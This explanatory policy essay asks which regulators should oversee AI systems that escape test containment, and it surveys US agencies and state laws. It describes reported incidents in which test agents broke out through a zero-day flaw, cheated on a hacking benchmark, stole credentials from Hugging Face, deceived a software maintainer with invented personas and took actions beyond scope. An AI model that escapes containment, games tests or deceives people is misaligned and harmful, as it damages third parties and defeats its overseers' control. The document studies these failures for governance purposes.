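# Who should regulate AI systems that can hack their way out of containment?

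## What does it mean for an AI system to hack its way out of containment?

Containment is the set of technical barriers meant to keep an AI system from acting on anything outside its test or work environment. The most common barrier is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a developer runs a model, usually without open internet access. An AI system escapes when it gets past its containment and acts on outside systems. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No public body clearly had the power to prevent this, require a report of it or order it stopped. Which body should have these powers depends a good deal on what the models did and who could have noticed.

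### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit security flaws. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) explains that it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. The models were supposed to hack, but nobody told them to leave the sandbox. They left to cheat on the test, getting out through a zero-day flaw, which is a security flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. They then broke into Hugging Face, which looked like it might hold the test's solutions, and took them.

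According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using software tools) reached the open internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system" that had left more than 17,000 events in the logs. The company had stopped the attack and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

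OpenAI also did not know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, the two companies found that login credentials collected by OpenAI's agents matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download, which would have been much worse.

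### The other cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three intrusions that the company, which makes the Claude models, found in 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. On the same day, OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) described its own model's part in the British case and one more intrusion. Meta disclosed its own case a day later; The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) carries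 the company's statement. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed several milder cases.

| Disclosed | Model and tester | What the model did | How it reached the outside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July and 9 September | Four Claude models, in tests built by the firm Irregular | Broke into real organisations' systems; in one case deleted records | Internet open by mistake | Anthropic |
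| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by UK AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs | Internet open on purpose | UK AISI |
| 4 August | OpenAI models, tested by Irregular | Exploited a real website that shared a fictional target's name | Internet open by mistake | OpenAI |
| 5 August | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, tested by Irregular | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Internet open by mistake | The Star |
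| 9 October | Claude, in tests and internal work | Submitted a sensitive form on a real website; ran commands on a server through a basic flaw | Various; in some cases worked around limits on its tools or on data | Anthropic |

The Meta entry is based on a short statement. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery points out that Meta has not confirmed a further press claim that the model altered the victim's internal systems. Anthropic named no organisations in October, but it disclosed that some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies and that it had briefed the White House. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic's tests had sent 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August, and a made-up homicide report to the authorities in Philadelphia.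 The government had not processed any of the applications when they came to light.

### Broken barriers, missing barriers and copied weights

News coverage tends to conflate a model that breaks through a barrier, a model that reaches real systems because someone left the barrier out by mistake, and a model that copies its own weights to another machine. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Models have broken through barriers, and several times they have reached real systems because people left a gap. None of the disclosures above reports a model copying its weights to another machine.

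The Hugging Face incident is the clear case of a broken barrier, but it was not the first at OpenAI. According to the company's technical report, agents in a training run had already used a different flaw in the same software to get online by 26 May.

Most of the other cases happened because the same barrier was missing. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers invented a company name for a simulated break-in, but the name matched a real web domain and the test machines had internet access nobody intended. Models from several developers then attacked the real site. A spokesperson for the firm told Reuters that Meta's case involved no "sandbox escape", which is a fair description of the mechanics. The distinction also matters to a regulator, because a routine inspection of the test set-up could have caught the open connection, whereas no checklist would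 have listed the flaw that OpenAI's models found.

In July Anthropic thought the missing barrier largely excused its models. It had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers took the run in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public registry, restarted the model from various points, and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it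 assumed the company was part of the exercise. A third stopped once it realised that its target was real, but when the researchers re-ran that moment it mostly carried on. Anthropic now writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

UK AISI's case also shows that whether a model technically escaped is a poor guide to how worried anyone should be. The institute had deliberately opened the internet connection to imitate the conditions of a real attacker, and it says explicitly that no model escaped a sandbox, but the behaviour was in some ways the most disturbing of the year. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer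 refused the code.

The reports about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, need similar care. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* attributes the test to an American firm, Frontier Security, although some readers thought it was a British government test. The firm had used UK AISI's standalone test software with network settings that already allowed connections to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model used that opening.

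Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself (copy its own weights elsewhere) in any of the three incidents it reported in July. OpenAI says its agents took credentials, private data and source code from Hugging Face. The weights of OpenAI's own models stayed where they were, and the company later moved them to restricted storage. This matters for designing a regulator because the agents attacked machines across the internet while the models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the attack by ending the test. If a model's weights reached a stranger's server, the developer could not stop it this way, and an order to the developer would achieve very little.

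### How capable the models are

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of UK AISI's hacking tests, where cheating means taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Every model tested did so at least some of the time. The rate depends heavily on the set-up. In the August incident, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) revisits, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs. When Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

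Those figures measure willingness more than skill. The break-in itself is a decent measure of skill. OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Irregular plays down what its own incident reveals about any particular model, arguing that the website had weak security and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time; each law that uses the idea sets its own threshold.) Irregular's argument is an odd reassurance, because many real websites have weak security.

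### Why unreleased models matter most

OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. It had no customers, and only a small number of employees used it. This is internal use, in which a developer runs a model inside the company, for testing or work, before or without releasing it. A law that takes effect when a company puts a model on the market would not have covered this model.

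Models used internally also tend to have the newest abilities and the fewest safeguards. To find out the worst a model can do, a developer has to turn off its filters, and it has to do so before release, when it knows least about the model. The public gets a more restricted version. Anthropic later found that the hacking filters on Fable 5, a model it sells, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion had fewer safeguards than any version available to paying customers.

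Training also happens inside the company, and it can make the problem worse by rewarding exploits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's investigation in which an agent that had to recreate a program exploited a flaw to get at the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. On 19 July, agents built on another internal model, a relative of OpenAI's next planned release, found keys that earlier agents had left in the company's network and used them to regain administrator access.

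Tests without filters are valuable because they are how people learn about these dangers, and a regulator who made them difficult could leave everyone more ignorant. But their value does not justify letting the developer alone decide how strong the sandbox has to be, when an escape could harm people who have no connection to the company. UK AISI, which runs such tests itself and so has reason to defend them, concluded that harm can now come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", and not only from misuse of public products.

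### Five oversight powers

A public body that oversees such systems can have up to five powers: to be informed, to test, to order a stop, to investigate and to penalise. Few bodies have all five, and a body with only one or two may be of little use when a system escapes.

The power to be informed means that a developer must tell the body about dangerous models, planned tests and incidents. This power matters most before an escape, because there can be warning signs. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and getting disallowed internet access. An alert on 27 June led staff to a hacking test that was using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over that service with administrator rights. Leaving state laws aside, OpenAI did not have to tell anyone outside the company about any of this. A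 warning could have helped Hugging Face, which did not learn whose agents had attacked it until nine days after the break-in began. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic wrote to them. When it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also turned a German wiki into a message board for tips on cheating, the company defended itself, according to Fortune (2026), by saying that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, which is an argument for creating one.

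The power to test lets the body examine a model and its sandbox before the dangerous work starts. Timing matters because once a model's weights are public, a bad test result comes too late to contain them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined a model whose maker planned to publish the weights within days of its launch. Testing also has limits. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and UK AISI's incident happened during a government test. An inspector who examined only the model and not the network settings would have missed most of the cases in the table.

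During an escape, the power that matters most is the power to make a developer end a test, shut down a model or cut its connections. UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its first alert, though the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. OpenAI was slower. On 27 June its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be halted. The company took the compromised service offline on 5 July, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July and the agents were on the internet the next day. After 20 July it acted firmly. It blocked the test, had shut down the workloads using that family of models by 23 July, and ended all training of the prototype two days later. OpenAI made each of these decisions at its own discretion.

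A body with the power to investigate can compel records, transcripts and testimony after an incident. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September is the best argument for this power. The company was candid, but its first account was too favorable to its models, and it took weeks of work on the full transcripts to see that. Outside experts have had access by agreement with the companies. OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, and Anthropic has signed terms with METR. Politicians have had to request information by letter. After Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent its chief executive a U.S. Senate letter (2026) about the company's sandboxing and monitoring. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI another U.S. Senate letter (2026), which asked for a list of every escape and asked whether the company had restricted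 what METR and Redwood could see.

A regulator needs the power to penalise developers, through fines or the loss of a permission, because caution slows them down while much of the harm falls on other people. OpenAI says it introduced its new controls "at the cost of research velocity", and a company that faces no penalty will be tempted to loosen such controls to regain speed. Lawsuits may supply part of the pressure, but they require a victim who knows who did it. Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for escapes. Anthropic found its intrusions because it searched for them, when no victim it could reach had complained, and a regulator that punished whatever such a search turned up would discourage other companies from searching. Penalties for hiding an escape, or for ignoring the alerts that came before it, would carry less of that risk.

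## Which US federal agencies have authority over such a system?

No federal agency has all five oversight powers over an AI system that escapes during an internal test. The agency with the most expertise in frontier models can test only what developers agree to show it. Other agencies can issue binding orders, but only to government departments, companies that mistreat consumers or companies that sell shares. A developer running a test on its own network may not fall into any of these groups. In June 2026 the White House added a review of new models that is officially voluntary but less so in practice. The review covers releases, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

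### CAISI: testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main tester of frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. The Biden administration created the center as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. No statute defines its job, so it can test a model only if the developer agrees.

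OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when the center renegotiated the two older deals, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements cover models before and after release. Developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). But companies can legally decline to sign. Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House publicly urged it to, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

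The center is also small. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the news site Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Transformer rates CAISI's people among the strongest technical talent in Washington, but adds that neither the companies nor the rest of the government have to listen to them. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports of that instruction.

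Its leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By October the administration had renamed the center again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that staff were reporting to the White House and that the center still had no permanent leader. Being closer to the president may give the testers more influence,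 but it also makes unfavorable test results easier to suppress.

### CISA: orders for government networks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend government and private networks. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the department can issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory security instructions for civilian federal agencies. These directives do not bind the military, the intelligence agencies or private companies.

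CISA could tell every civilian department to stop using a developer's products, as the Department of Homeland Security did in 2017 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Losing federal customers would hurt the developer, but it would not stop a test running on the developer's own machines.

CISA will have more authority over private companies once it finishes a rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The rule will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. It was due in autumn 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In July 2026 CISA expected to finish it in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key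 cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It was still not final on 4 September, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) said it "may finally be taking shape".

Even once final, the rule would fit an escape badly because it requires victims to report. Hugging Face might have had to tell CISA about the intrusion, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI knew more, or at least had the records, but would have had to report only if the events counted as a substantial incident on its own network. They arguably did, since its agents had taken over an internal service with administrator rights by 5 July, but that will depend on the definitions in the final rule. Under the act, CISA can subpoena a covered company that it believes has failed to report, and the Justice Department can enforce the subpoena in court. The act also largely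 prevents agencies from using a company's report to take action against it, which sensibly encourages reporting but leaves penalties to somebody else.

### The FTC and the SEC: consumers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest relevant mandate of any existing regulator. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, so a developer that promised strong containment but used a weak sandbox could be violating the Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

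The FTC has long applied its unfairness standard to companies with poor data security, and a federal appeals court accepted that use in 2015 in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. The standard could plausibly extend to a company whose AI system escapes containment during a test. People whose data sits on a hacked server cannot avoid the harm, because they have never heard of the test. But the commission would have to show substantial injury to consumers. The theft of Hugging Face's private code and credentials seriously harmed a company, but harm to consumers would be harder to show.

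The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can order companies to file special reports even when it suspects no violation. In 2025 it used that power to question OpenAI, Meta and others about companion chatbots. It can also ask a court for an injunction. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 and has to wait until the company breaks an order or a specific rule. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order because it told a laboratory to have reasonable security without saying what that meant, so any order about sandboxes would have to be specific. The present administration has also shown little interest in such cases. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations that might burden AI innovation.

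The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has since 2023 required public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule did not apply to OpenAI in the July incident because the company was privately owned at the time. It may come to cover AI developers as they go public. Anthropic disclosed a confidential filing for a stock market listing on the day of the June executive order, and OpenAI was reportedly considering one, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

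A stock market listing would only partly close the gap in federal authority. The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. When Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service, it endangered the other company. Meta is also so large that few intrusions of that size would matter to its investors. The SEC can punish a company for misleading shareholders about an escape, but it has no authority over how the company builds a sandbox.

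### The NSA and Executive Order 14409

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and helps protect classified and military networks. It has no general authority over what private companies do with their software. Its role in AI oversight comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".

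The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop those tests and design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use it early. The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". That date may be earlier than the public release, which news reports usually give as the end of the window. If a developer intends to keep a model in-house, there is no planned release date from which to count the 30 days.

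Under the order's disclaimer on licensing, nothing in the same section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But the section does not take away powers that agencies have from elsewhere, and a later clause expressly preserves them. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House says it completed the framework on time but refuses to say what is in it. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) counts the deadline as missed because nobody publicly confirmed a framework by 1 August. Little public information is available to settle the dispute. The threshold and the tests are classified. The framework is not, but an official said this did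 not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Only participating companies will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it is unclear whether allied governments could be among the trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

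Keeping the hacking tests secret makes some sense, because adversaries could learn from a published test what to look for, and developers could train for it. There seems to be less reason to keep the rules on access, deadlines and confidentiality secret.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, now known as Gold Eagle. It put the Treasury in the lead, alongside CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The Treasury's unusual role reflects the worries of its secretary, Scott Bessent. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* recounts that he met bank chiefs in April about the risks from Anthropic's Mythos and then helped to shape the order.

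The Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects flaws that AI models and people discover, checks that they are real and stops teams from duplicating work. Engineers from government and industry then decide which to fix first. A senior official told The Record in the summer that the clearinghouse was already collecting and validating flaws, and that its administrators were building a way to pass them on without leaks. Joining is voluntary and does not oblige members to report anything, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

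This could reduce the damage from an escape, because a model has fewer ways into a patched server. It might have fixed the flaw that OpenAI's agents used to get out, if somebody had found it first. But it collects information about vulnerable software, and a developer whose agents are misbehaving doesn't have to report this to it.

### How voluntary is the review?

The release of GPT-5.6 was the first real test of the arrangement, and it began before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

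OpenAI agreed and opened the model to around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), also report that customers had to be cleared first, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI objected to making this arrangement the "long-term default" because it kept the model from users and from people who defend networks.

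CAISI then ran further tests while technical staff from OpenAI stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model widely two days later. The White House rejected this account. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

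That is correct about what the order requires, and OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without violating it. But Anthropic had lost two products to an export control order two weeks earlier, and any sensible company would have taken the next request seriously. Spencer Fane's lawyers argue that the threat of criminal penalties in the Anthropic case made the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". That seems about right for the release of a flagship product, where the government knows the launch is coming and the company has a lot to lose.

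The government's leverage does not necessarily extend to internal tests. While officials were deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on, OpenAI was running hacking tests on a dangerous version of the same model inside the company. The later warning signs appeared, and the agents reached the open internet, between the limited preview and the public launch. The review did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this.

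### The case for voluntary arrangements

The administration's main argument is competition with China. Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order in May because he did not want to get in the way of the US lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). In the signed order, the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Bessent puts it more cautiously, as an attempt to balance innovation and safety while keeping the lead.

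A stronger, practical argument for voluntary arrangements is that they were available immediately. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but within a few weeks of the order the government had examined GPT-5.6, and Google had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, as Forlini notes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Companies that cooperate willingly may also share more than a statute would require, and officials can change an informal process as models change. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went further and promised the White House internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), calls the result a self-regulatory framework. The phrase "morally binding" suggests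 that a company that breaks its promise would face no legal penalty.

Critics reply that outsiders cannot hold anyone to rules they cannot read. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and wrote that the rules for such an important technology should not be secret and voluntary. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from the companies have not been enough. He wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate and more visibility into internal use. In October, Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) likewise called for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as on public releases.

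Five Democratic senators appealed to the administration's own priorities in criticising the policy. In a letter of 3 August, which Spencer Fane summarises, they argued that ad hoc and unpredictable restrictions damage American competitiveness and push customers towards Chinese models. This is a good reply to the argument about China, because a company can plan around a known rule, even a strict one, more easily than around a request that arrives the day before launch.

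One critic's remedy would not have helped in July, though, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written in the spring, called for regulators with the power to pause a deployment, perhaps at the FTC. To protect innovation, they would leave training and testing alone and step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available.

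### Could an agency stretch an old law?

The most obvious source of authority is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order on AI. Companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how their models performed in safety tests. The department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

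A revived version of the order could give the government the power to be informed, including about models still inside the company, because it applies to training rather than release. It would be much weaker on everything else. The order relied on a provision that lets the government survey industry to learn what the country can produce. Asking a developer what it is training fits that purpose reasonably well, but ordering it to stop a test does not. The act also lets the president require companies to give priority to defence contracts. This power might be used to obtain a model for testing, but that would be a novel use and a company could contest it. Congress also has to keep renewing these parts of the act.

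Courts have become less willing to accept such novel readings of agencies' powers. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court had already required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress before claiming power over questions of great economic and political significance. An agency would very likely need such authorisation to set up a licensing system for frontier AI.

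*Loper Bright* still allows agencies the discretion that Congress deliberately gives them, sometimes with a word like "reasonable". The FTC is in a better position than most agencies because Congress chose the broad word "unfair" and later set a test for it. An FTC case against one developer over one badly built sandbox might survive in court. A general FTC code for containing AI models would be much riskier, and CISA would have almost no chance of extending its authority over government networks to OpenAI's.

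The rulings also matter only when somebody sues. OpenAI complied with the White House's request in June, so no court has considered whether the government could have compelled it to. The limits that *Loper Bright* puts on formal rules don't apply to informal pressure, which gives officials a somewhat unhealthy incentive to prefer it.

### The missing investigator

Until January 2025, the government had a Cyber Safety Review Board that investigated what went wrong in major cyber incidents. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, under an order from President Biden, with members from government and industry. It worked somewhat like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. For each incident it chose, the board interviewed the people involved and published its findings with recommendations.

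The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, from 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It reached this conclusion without subpoena power. Its reliance on companies' cooperation and its industry members' potential conflicts of interest limited its ability to investigate.

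In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then studying Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. The FBI can still investigate crimes and CISA can help a victim recover, but neither has the job of explaining publicly why a developer's containment failed. After the Hugging Face incident, that work fell to OpenAI and the outside researchers it had agreed to work with.

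### Applying the five powers to an escape

The table shows each agency's position towards a private developer.

| Agency | Be informed | Test | Order a stop | Investigate | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No |
| CISA | From critical infrastructure companies, once its rule is final | No | Federal civilian agencies only | Subpoena over unreported incidents, once its rule is final | No fines of its own |
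| FTC | Can demand reports | No | Through a court, or an order after a case | Yes, for unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly after a company breaks an earlier order or a rule |
| SEC | Material incidents at public companies | No | No | Yes, for securities violations | Yes, for securities violations |
| NSA | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No |
| Treasury (Gold Eagle) | Software flaws that participants share | No | No | No | No |

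Suppose a private developer runs a hacking test, with the filters off, on a research prototype it will never sell. CAISI could examine the prototype if the developer offered it, and the NSA could judge whether it was a covered model if the developer asked, but neither agency could require a review. They also wouldn't necessarily look at the sandbox, since their job is to measure what the model can do.

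If the developer's monitoring raises an alert, no federal law requires the developer to report it, and without a report the agencies would not know to use whatever powers they have. If the model gets out and breaks into another company, the victim may eventually have to report the attack to CISA. CISA can help the victim and warn other likely targets, but it cannot order the developer to shut the model down. The FTC could ask a court to order a shutdown, but it would first have to prepare a case about harm to consumers. That would almost certainly take longer than the half a day or so in which OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

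In practice, someone at the White House would call the company's chief executive. The call would probably work if the company wanted the government's goodwill, as the request about GPT-5.6 did. It would work less well if the developer thought its model was harmless or was already fighting the administration. The White House would also have to know whom to call, and in July nobody could have told it until the 20th, a week after the intrusion ended.

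## Do US state laws require a developer to report an escape?

In July 2026 OpenAI probably did not have to tell any state that its models had escaped. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. Such reports could give the early warning that no federal law provides. But only California's law was in force at the time, and the three laws' shared definition of a critical safety incident fits the Hugging Face incident poorly.

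### Who has to report, and to whom

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, and only they face fines. A model trained with less computing power falls outside the law, however well it hacks. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it.

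New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally broader. The original bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that showed an increased risk of mass harm, which describes the July incident fairly well. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition instead and covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

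Illinois followed in early July 2026, just before OpenAI's agents reached the open internet. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's law. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state had done, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

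| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits and safety frameworks from 2028 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
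| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer must report even when an outside firm runs the test. The fines are small. The maximum for a first violation equals 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could be fined.

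### What counts as a critical safety incident

The laws list four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers "bodily injury" as a result.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and does harm.
3. A "loss of control" over a frontier model kills or injures somebody.
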